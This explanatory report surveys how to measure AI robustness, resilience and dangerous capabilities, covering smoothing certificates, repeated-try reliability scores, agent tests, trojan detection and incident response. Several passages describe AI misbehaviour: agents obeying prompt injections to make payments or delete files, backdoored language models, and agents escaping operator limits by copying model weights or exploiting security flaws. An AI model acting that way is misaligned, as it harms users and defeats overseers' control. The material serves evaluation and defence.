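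If each call has only ten versions, testers can try them all. Usually there are far too many possible changes for that, so testers use an attack, a program that searches for the most damaging one. The search can miss damaging changes, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a weak search makes the system look more robust than it is.

### A certified guarantee

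A certificate sets a lower limit on a system's robustness by proving that no change within a stated size can alter the system's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for one widely used method, randomized smoothing. The method takes a classifier, which is a system that sorts inputs into fixed classes, and runs it on many copies of an input, each with random noise added. It then returns the class that comes up most often. The certificate covers this whole arrangement, known as the smoothed classifier, and not the original classifier alone.

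For two classes, the guarantee is:

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel.
- p is the probability that the original classifier picks the winning class on a noisy copy. It has to be above one half.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.
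- The radius is the size of change that the smoothed classifier provably tolerates. To find the size of a change, square the change in each number, add the squares and take the square root.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who stays just inside that radius could change one pixel by 64% of the full range, or a thousand pixels by about 2% each, without changing the answer.

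The proof rests on the most fragile classifier that could have produced the observed p. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier's two classes meet at a flat boundary, perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of size d lowers its winning probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.64 lowers it from 90% to 50%, where the vote could go either way. Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee holds however the network works inside.

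The price is accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and chose the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Correct and certified | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. A certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because testers estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. The proof shows only that the answer stays the same, so testers still have to check whether it is right.

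### Why language models are different

The certificate depends on a distance that is meaningful to the people who use it. With Gaussian noise, the usual kind, the certificate covers only a ball, which extends equally far in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes efforts to certify other shapes, along with several negative results about the method.

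Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between two prompts. "He is breathing" and "he is not breathing" differ by one word but need opposite responses, while "My husband collapsed" and "the man I married is on the floor" need the same response despite their different wording. A tester could count changed words, but a certificate covering any three changed words would include changes that ought to alter the answer and leave out most paraphrases. A tester could instead add noise to the lists of numbers that a language model converts words into, but nobody could then say which prompts lay within the radius.

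Smoothing is also hard to apply to free-text output because it takes a vote among fixed classes, such as the five priorities a model might assign to calls. To use it on a chatbot that writes paragraphs, someone first has to decide when two paragraphs count as the same answer.

Testers of language models mostly apply a list of changes to the input, such as paraphrases, new formats and translations, and report accuracy over the list. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will be accurate on untested wordings.

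### Right every time

Language models can also give different answers to the same input. If a system has a 95% chance of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, it will be right eight times in a row about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). If it instead always fails on the same 5% of inputs and never on the rest, it will be right eight times in a row on 95% of inputs. Testers have to repeat each input to distinguish these two cases.

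Two scores with similar names describe these repeats. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system gets right at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share it gets right on all k. For the independent system above, pass@8 is practically 100% and pass^8 is 66%. Pass@k makes sense when something can pick out the good answer, as when a programmer runs several versions of a program and keeps the one that works. Pass^k is more suitable for emergency calls, because each caller gets only one answer and the city needs every answer to be right.

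*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to questions that most people find easy. The Google researchers wrote 544 prompts in 20 categories, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple instruction. The prompts form 136 families, each with one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The strictest score, family pass⁴, counts a family only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries.

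The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and they showed they could do the task in every family. But they averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the model that scored 92.4% as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at its best and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

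A model with 97% accuracy and randomly scattered errors would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. This is fairly good news for testers, because a weakness that recurs in the same kind of task is easier to find and to warn users about. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% miscounting objects.

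Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had answered it wrongly at least once in four tries, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. The exam therefore does not measure how often models fail on everyday questions in general. It does show that single-try accuracy can hide failures on simple tasks, and its format would suit narrower uses. For example, a city could write families of emergency calls in which the patient's condition stays the same while the wording and background change.

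Small error rates matter more when a system has to complete many steps without a mistake. If each step has a 96% chance of success, a chain of 17 independent steps fails slightly more often than it succeeds. At 98%, the chain has to be 35 steps long before failure is more likely than success.

### Agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents. They use "reliability" more broadly than NIST does, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its success) and safety.

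The study used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. It left out the other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. The team ran each task five times, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that tools returned.

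Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning hurt performance more, though the effect varied greatly between models. Passing a test of technical faults is therefore poor evidence that an agent will understand a customer's unusually worded request.

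Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs scores 0.36, while one that fails every time scores a perfect 1, so a buyer needs to see accuracy alongside this score.

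The team acknowledges several limits to the study. It covers two benchmarks and uses only one software framework around the models for each, and another framework could give quite different results. A language model judged whether agents had broken safety rules. The team left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, also describes a pattern of many harmless failures and a few severe ones. It warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks and the choice of judge.

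Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so a high score in their study is not evidence of security. A deployed agent reads web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote, and these may contain hostile instructions, known as prompt injections. An agent that obeys them may make a payment or delete a file, which is harder to undo than faulty text. Testers can place such instructions in realistic material and count how often the agent obeys them. They also need to count how often it still completes the user's task, because otherwise an agent that ignores everything it reads would score perfectly. Attackers can revise their text after each failure, so the tests need worst-case scoring, and a fixed list of known attacks gives only an upper limit on the agent's robustness.

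### What government programmes achieved

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA's announcement (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a vision system misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Defences at the time protected against particular attacks known in advance, and GARD was meant to produce defences that worked more generally.

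GARD produced shared tools for measuring robustness. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed in which researchers could run their defences against known attacks, alter the scenario and get repeatable results. Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library from outside the programme that GARD helped to develop further. *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, 2024) reports that the agency passed defensive technology from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2024. Researchers can use a testbed to compare defences fairly, but not to show that a defence will withstand attacks nobody has written yet. Defending against such attacks was the harder part of GARD's aim.

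NIST had a larger role in TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. A trojan is a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears in the input, such as a certain phrase or a sticker in a photograph. Ordinary robustness tests are likely to miss it, because the model may tolerate every natural change and fail only on the attacker's trigger. Research teams in TrojAI therefore had to examine finished models and work out which had trojans.

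NIST tested the teams' trojan detectors on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST staff and their partners trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans. They gave the teams some models to practise on and kept others back for testing. Each team sent its detector to NIST as a sealed software package, which ran on machines with no network connection. If the teams had received the test models, people could have inspected them by hand, and the scores would no longer have measured automatic detection alone. The arrangement also kept information about the hidden triggers from leaking. Test rounds began in 2020 with image classifiers and later included language models with up to nine billion parameters.

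Two approaches to detection emerged. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical anomalies. It is fast but worked much less well on large models. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the competition. Methods that worked on images often needed a lot of rework for text. Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass.

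Reese and colleagues report that, despite the programme, defenders still cannot remove a trojan and be certain that the model is clean, and they call the security of today's largest language models an unsolved challenge. The testing arrangement may be the more useful result for anyone designing a federal centre. It shows that NIST can build thousands of test cases, keep them secret and run outsiders' software on them for years, while publishing the scores and much of the data.

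NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them. Its topics include evasion (altering an input to cause an error), poisoning (tampering with training data), breaches of privacy, and abuse. It treats predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI, as HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* notes. NIST intends the taxonomy to provide a common language for other standards and practice guides. The taxonomy also helps with the second step of the procedure, because a tester can use its terms to replace "secure against attack", which is too vague to test, with a claim such as "resists evasion by an attacker who can alter the audio but cannot see the model". The tester still has to add the limits and the score.

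### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

International standards already cover part of this work. The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021), a technical report, gives an overview of methods, with a typical workflow and a list of statistical metrics. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a full standard, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a network has some robustness property. Part 3 will do the same for statistical methods. It became a registered draft in December 2025, and voting on it has since closed.

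Parts 2 and 3 cover how to carry out an assessment. Their scope statements do not mention pass marks or the changes a particular product must tolerate, and do not specifically address language models, agents or repeated tries. A city could name the series in a contract to settle the method, but it would have to specify the noise level and the acceptable loss of accuracy itself. A federal centre could help here, for example by developing a standard way to describe a set of permitted changes to text and to report how often a system is right on every try.

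### When the test is weak

Defences in this field often look strong because the tests were weak. Cohen and colleagues point out that most early heuristic defences for image classifiers, those without a proof, later failed against stronger attacks. This often happens without any cheating. Developers design a defence against certain attacks, test it on those same attacks, and stop when the attacks no longer work. A defence can also keep a search program from finding damaging changes to an image without protecting the classifier from them, and a different search will then find them.

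A reviewer can spot much of this without repeating the whole test. The first check is whether the attackers knew how the defence worked and designed an attack for it. If they only ran standard attacks from a library, the score is a rather loose upper limit on robustness.

Testers can also spot a faulty attack from the results. As they allow larger changes, accuracy under attack should keep falling and approach zero once the attacker may replace the whole input. If it levels off well above zero, the attack is probably broken. Random changes should not do more damage than a purposeful search. If ten times as much searching still finds new failures, the testers stopped too early. A certified system's accuracy under attack cannot be lower than its certified accuracy for the same set of changes, so if it is, one of the calculations is wrong.

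Sampling error and leaked test questions can make a system look better than it is. So can a poor choice of test cases, even when the attack is sound. Reese and colleagues report an example from a TrojAI round on language models. To enter the official test, a trojaned model needed triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. On that test, which had twelve models, four teams' detectors separated clean models from trojaned ones perfectly. Testers then tried the detectors on another twelve models, which NIST had trained but left out because their triggers were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

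The same check on an earlier round, with smaller question-answering models, found only a slight drop for most detectors, so nobody could have predicted the result without running the check. The 95% rule was a sensible way to get clear test cases, but it also excluded the models on which some of the best detectors did badly. A reviewer should ask which cases the testers excluded and have some of them run.

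## Measuring resilience

A robustness test checks whether an AI system goes wrong under difficult conditions. A resilience test measures how much of the service keeps running after something has gone wrong, and how long the rest takes to return. A system can do well on the first test and badly on the second, as the emergency line did when a storm cut off its data centre.

A resilience test covers the whole service, so the result depends on staff, contracts and spare equipment as well as the model. If the model loses power, for example, staff have to call the supplier and send callers straight to dispatchers. Two cities could use the same model and get very different results because only one had trained its dispatchers to rank calls by hand. CAISSI could study in its own laboratory how a model behaves when its inputs stop or arrive corrupted, but it could not measure a city's resilience there.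 It would have to supply a method that cities, hospitals and banks could use to test their own services.

### Running the test

Testers first define normal function, for example as the share of calls the system ranks correctly in an ordinary week. Then they introduce a fault. Doing this on a live emergency line would endanger callers, so most tests have to use a copy of the service and recorded calls, with real dispatchers. The dispatchers should not know when the fault is coming, because people who expect a fault find it sooner.

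A power cut is the obvious fault to try, but it sets off alarms. A faulty audio filter that removes part of each caller's speech is a harder test of detection, because the system goes on giving confident answers. For that fault, the testers might record the following:

| Measurement | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the start of the fault until somebody who can act on it notices | 6 hours |
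| Depth of loss | The lowest level of function, compared with normal | 60% of rankings correct, against 95% |
| Performance of the fallback | The level of function while a substitute runs | 80%, with dispatchers ranking calls by hand |
| Time to recovery | From the start of the fault until function returns to normal and stays there | 24 hours |

A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined failure, is cheaper. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for the intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes how Google builds similar exercises from its own past incidents. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run two with companies. In the second, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative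 (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows who may switch the system off, but they don't measure how long that takes or how accurately tired dispatchers rank calls.

The professional association ISACA found that 71% of organisations had not run AI incident response exercises, as reported in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026). Tests also need to be repeated, because dispatchers who rarely rank calls by hand will probably get worse at it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers to test their containment procedures for AI agents every quarter.

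### Adding up the loss

Depth and duration can go into one number:

loss = ∫(1 − Q(t)/Q₀) dt

Q(t) is the level of function at time t, and Q₀ is the normal level. The expression in brackets is the fraction of normal function missing at each moment, and the integral adds up those fractions over time to give a result in hours of complete outage. Earthquake engineers use much the same calculation for damaged buildings and utilities.

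In the audio-filter example, function has two levels, so the integral is just a sum:

| Phase | Correct rankings | Function missing | Duration | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone notices | 60% | 1 − 60/95 = 0.368 | 6 hours | 2.21 hours |
| Dispatchers rank by hand | 80% | 1 − 80/95 = 0.158 | 18 hours | 2.84 hours |
| Total | | | 24 hours | 5.05 hours |

The storm stopped the line completely for four hours, a loss of 4. The audio fault cost more, although the line never stopped answering.

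The city can also use this sum to decide what to improve. Detecting the fault in three hours instead of six saves 1.1 hours of loss. Halving the fallback's shortfall, by raising its accuracy from 80% to 87.5%, saves 1.4 hours. Improving the fallback saves more because the fallback runs for three times as long as the fault goes undetected. Detecting the fault one hour earlier saves about as much as raising the fallback's accuracy by two percentage points, so the city can compare the price of an alarm with the price of training.

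These figures assume that repair takes 18 hours after detection. If the supplier will restore the system at a fixed time whatever the city does, detecting the fault an hour earlier only replaces an hour at 60% service with one at 80%, and saves 0.21 hours instead of 0.37. If a fault goes unnoticed for more than about 7.7 hours, the first phase loses more service than the second, and halving the detection time becomes the better choice.

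The loss also depends on the choice of Q. If calls fell evenly into five priorities, random guessing would get 20% of them right, so a system that gets 60% right has lost more of its usefulness than the raw percentage suggests. Measuring Q as the gain over guessing raises the loss from 5.05 to 6.4 hours.

A 1% loss for 500 hours and a complete outage for five hours both give a total of 5, but they would do very different harm to people with heart attacks. The formula also treats an hour at four in the morning like an hour on New Year's Eve, unless testers weight each hour by the number of calls. It leaves out the queue of waiting calls that the storm wiped out. Testers should publish the whole curve of Q over time along with the total. They also need a separate estimate of how often each fault happens, because the test begins with the fault already in place.

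### What monitoring can see

A service cannot switch to its fallback until somebody notices the fault, so monitoring is part of resilience. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which CAISI published in March as NIST AI 800-4, examined how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The team first drafted monitoring categories from 23 papers, with some suggestions from three language models. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops, for 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 participants in a NIST consortium on AI. (These add up to 216, though the report also gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, while the literature review grew to 87 papers.

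The report has six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Resilience falls mainly under the first two, which cover whether a system still works as intended and whether its service stays consistent. Operational monitoring received relatively little attention in both the workshops and the papers.

Several of the gaps that Rao and colleagues found would prevent an organisation from calculating its loss. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, without which there is no Q₀. They lacked reliable correct answers to check outputs against, and according to the literature, such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. On the emergency line, the right priority for a call may become clear only when the hospital makes a diagnosis two days later, so a monitor that relies on diagnoses could not have caught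 the audio fault in six hours. Participants also had trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many machines. When monitoring found an anomaly, some did not know what the plan was or who was responsible for fixing it.

The report lists the difficulties well, but it is poor evidence of how common they are. CAISI chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops, and staff worked from notes because they did not record any of the three workshops. Rao and colleagues describe their main contribution as documenting the problems and experts' views, and they leave solutions to later work.

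### Drift and silent updates

Some AI failures are gradual. In drift, the world comes to differ from the data developers used to build the system, or the system's performance decays for some other reason. Suppose the people who call the emergency line change over the years, and accuracy falls by one percentage point a month. After a year the loss is equivalent to about 550 hours (23 days) of complete outage, more than a hundred times the loss from the audio fault.

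Small monthly falls in accuracy are hard to detect. If supervisors check 400 random calls a month, chance will typically move the result by about one percentage point in either direction. An alarm set at 90% accuracy would probably go off in about the fifth month, after a loss of almost 100 hours. Time to detection is also hard to define because drift has no obvious start. Testers can measure it from when function falls below a stated level, such as 93%.

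Suppliers cause a different problem when they update a model without telling the customer. The city set its baseline by testing one version, but callers now use a different one. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to adapt to suppliers' rapid releases and to check new features before they went into use.

The city can detect a silent update by replaying the same recorded calls every night. Because the recordings never change, a shift in the results beyond ordinary random variation means that the system has changed. For the same reason, the replay cannot detect drift among callers. Detecting that drift requires new calls whose correct priorities somebody has worked out, which is slower and costs more. A resilience test should include both faults, because a service may detect one quickly and miss the other.

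### Many services, one model

In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, banks and retailers around the world at once. Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response* treats the outage as a warning for AI. The cause was an ordinary software fault, so the case is only an analogy, but a fault in one AI model could likewise disrupt many services that depend on it.

Suppose ten cities each have an emergency system that is down 1% of the time. If the systems use separate models that fail independently, all ten will almost never be down together. If they share one model, and its failures cause all the downtime, all ten will be down together 1% of the time. Testing the cities one by one would not reveal this difference, because each city's average loss is the same in both cases. The difference matters because a city in trouble can often pass calls to its neighbour,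 but not when the neighbour's system is down too.

One test of resilience is to switch off a model for every service that depends on it and see which fallbacks still work. Some may fail because a backup product from another company can run on the same model under a different name. A city can ask its own suppliers which models they use, but it cannot find out what its neighbours use. A federal centre could at least record which essential services depend on which models, though companies would have to agree to share that information.

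### Going back to the old version

The usual fix for a bad software update is to reinstall the previous version. With an AI system this may not be possible, because the supplier may have withdrawn the old model, or the organisation using the system may have rewritten its instructions to suit the new model. Reinstalling the old version also leaves the bad output in place. If the faulty system wrote summaries into patients' records, someone still has to find and correct them.

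Openly released models make rollback easier for a city that has downloaded one, because it can keep the old copy for as long as it likes. But the developer cannot recall a dangerous release, and a participant in the NIST workshops called such models "impossible to retract".

Agents can also take actions that nobody can undo, such as paying a fraudster or sending an ambulance to the wrong side of town. Kovrr, which sells cyber-risk services and so has an interest in the subject, sensibly suggests that organisations list such actions in advance and require confirmation before an agent takes one. Organisations should also treat a restart as a separate risk, and AWS recommends that more than one person authorise it.

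Operators who cannot tell how far a problem has spread may shut down far more than necessary, which makes the loss larger. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) argues that existing incident frameworks do not deal adequately with AI systems whose reasons nobody can observe and whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control. It proposes to assess systems by observability (whether operators can see what is happening) and controllability (whether they can contain it). For the emergency line, this could mean that operators can switch off the ranking of calls in one language while calls in other languages are still ranked.

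### Incidents during training and evaluation

CAISSI has published advice on one kind of failure, which occurs when an agent breaks out of the limits that its operator set. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) came out in October. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision:

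| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get the organisation and its staff ready |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

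The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without anyone's instruction and that compromises human oversight or the limits on the agent's task. The definition excludes cases where an agent obeys a hostile instruction hidden in a web page, because an adversary instructed it. It also excludes power cuts and slow declines in accuracy. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Near-misses are worth recording because serious incidents may be too rare to show which controls are weak.

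The practices advise operators to prepare by giving agents only the access they need, limiting their network connections to an approved list, and building ways to stop them quickly. Operators should pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. They should also expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the security settings. The practices also call for drills, which could produce the same measurements as the emergency-line test. For example, testers could have a script imitate an agent that contacts a forbidden server, then time the alert and the shutdown.

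A short recovery time may not be a good result if the operator restarts an agent before fixing the vulnerability it exploited, because the agent could exploit it again. Testers should therefore treat recovery as complete only after somebody has verified the containment. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to score the severity of incidents, but list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until somebody develops a common scale, two laboratories could grade the same escape differently.

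### What banks and power grids already do

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. One of its six pillars is resilience, described as the ability to detect, contain, recover from and remediate failures while critical business continues. The framework also suggests matching the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. By that reasoning, a simple program that can start payments may need more protection than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework is not binding on banks, and according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it does not set supervisory expectations.

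British bank regulators go further in their general rules on resilience. They require a bank to decide in advance how much disruption each important service can tolerate, and to test whether it would stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. This approach transfers well to AI, because a city that sets its limit after the test will be tempted to choose one it has just met.

Electricity companies use a measure close to the loss integral. They add up the minutes of interruption for all customers and divide by the number of customers. They count power as either on or off, but an AI service can be 60% right, so the AI version needs the extra term for depth. Utilities often exclude the days of the worst storms, which is reasonable for judging routine maintenance, but a resilience report that did the same would omit the events it is meant to assess.

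Grid operators also plan for the loss of any single major component, such as a power line or a generator. Equivalent planning for AI services should cover the loss of the shared model, not just the loss of one city's connection to it.

Failures are harder to detect in AI services than in electricity supply or banking. Customers notice a power cut at once, and a bank can check its payments against a ledger, but an AI service that prioritises emergency calls has no record of the correct priorities to check against. A method borrowed from either industry will probably make AI services look more resilient than they are unless it also tests faults that trigger no alarm.

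### How far the standards have got

Standards for AI resilience are less mature than those for robustness, where the ISO/IEC 24029 series already includes a full standard. Resilience has definitions, guidelines and playbooks, but apparently no comparable standard for measuring loss and recovery. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that they had no standards against which to monitor deployed systems.

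General guidance covers part of the gap. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, sets out NIST's advice on responding to cybersecurity incidents, and the October practices build on it. Industry guidance includes the *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which contains sample playbooks for poisoned training data and prompt injection. These documents help an organisation prepare for incidents, but they do not measure its resilience.

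NIST was still defining the subject in May 2026. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a workshop that month, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm caused by the systems' misuse or malfunction. They planned one line of work on each and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report in November. The future work it lists includes updating the cybersecurity guideline and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

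A first standard for AI resilience could leave the tolerable loss to be set in each contract. It would specify a set of faults (including a silent one), when timing starts, and how to report Q.

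## Measuring dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them

Tests of robustness and resilience measure how well an AI system does its intended job. CAISSI's remit, by contrast, is mainly to assess whether a capable model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether safeguards would prevent it. No single test can settle this, so evaluators have to combine the results of several.

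### From a capability to a risk

Evaluators first find out what the model can do, then whether those capabilities help a person do harm, and then how well the safeguards prevent that harm. Finally, they estimate the risk that remains.

An example with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. Suppose that 1,000 people a year want to use a model for a harmful task, and that 30% of them would succeed without the model and 45% with it. Without safeguards, the model adds 150 successes. If safeguards permanently turn away 90% of these people, the model adds 15.

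Most safeguard tests count blocked attempts, though, and people can try again. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of being blocked, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting through at least once, and the model adds about 132 successes. Blocking 95% of attempts would reduce the added successes to about 96. Closing each account after three blocked attempts would reduce them to about 41, if people could not open new accounts.

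Laboratory tests cannot measure how many people would try to misuse a dangerous capability. Evaluators have to get that number from intelligence agencies and the police, and it is usually a guess.

| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | The model has relevant knowledge | Whether a person could use it |
| Simulated attack | The model can carry out the task in that setting | Whether real defenders would stop it |
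| Uplift study | People do better on the chosen task with the model | Whether this holds for the real task and real attackers |
| Safeguard test | How well the safeguards resist the attacks tried | Whether a new attack would work |
| Alignment test | How the model behaves in the situations tried | How it behaves elsewhere |

Evaluators can stop early if a model clearly lacks a dangerous capability, because then there is nothing to safeguard. But they first have to try hard to bring out the model's best performance, which is why CAISI tested some American models with their outer safeguards switched off.

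### Testing what a model can do

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. CAISI (2026) ran it on cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check the set-up. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
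|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
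| Three mathematics competitions | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results if the probability of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

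CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek itself reported that the model matched models only about two months old.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, was probably the most capable of its kind when Z.ai released it in June. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, it scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

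CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, one week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code they like, while the most cyber-capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

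The two institutes also tested Kimi K3's ability to attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

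UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once given a way in. They note that their test network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that had been built in deliberately. Success there is good evidence that the model can plan and carry out a long attack, but weaker evidence that it could do so against a company with a competent security team.

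White House officials reportedly ordered a pause on public model reports in June, but CAISI still published these two assessments in July and an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September.

### Are the comparisons with Chinese models fair?

CAISSI has a stake in the results of its model assessments. According to NIST, its purposes include assessing international competition in AI and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. NIST's list of the centre's publications since June 2025 includes assessments of named models, all of them Chinese. The centre also tests American models, but it cannot show that it treats both alike unless it publishes those results.

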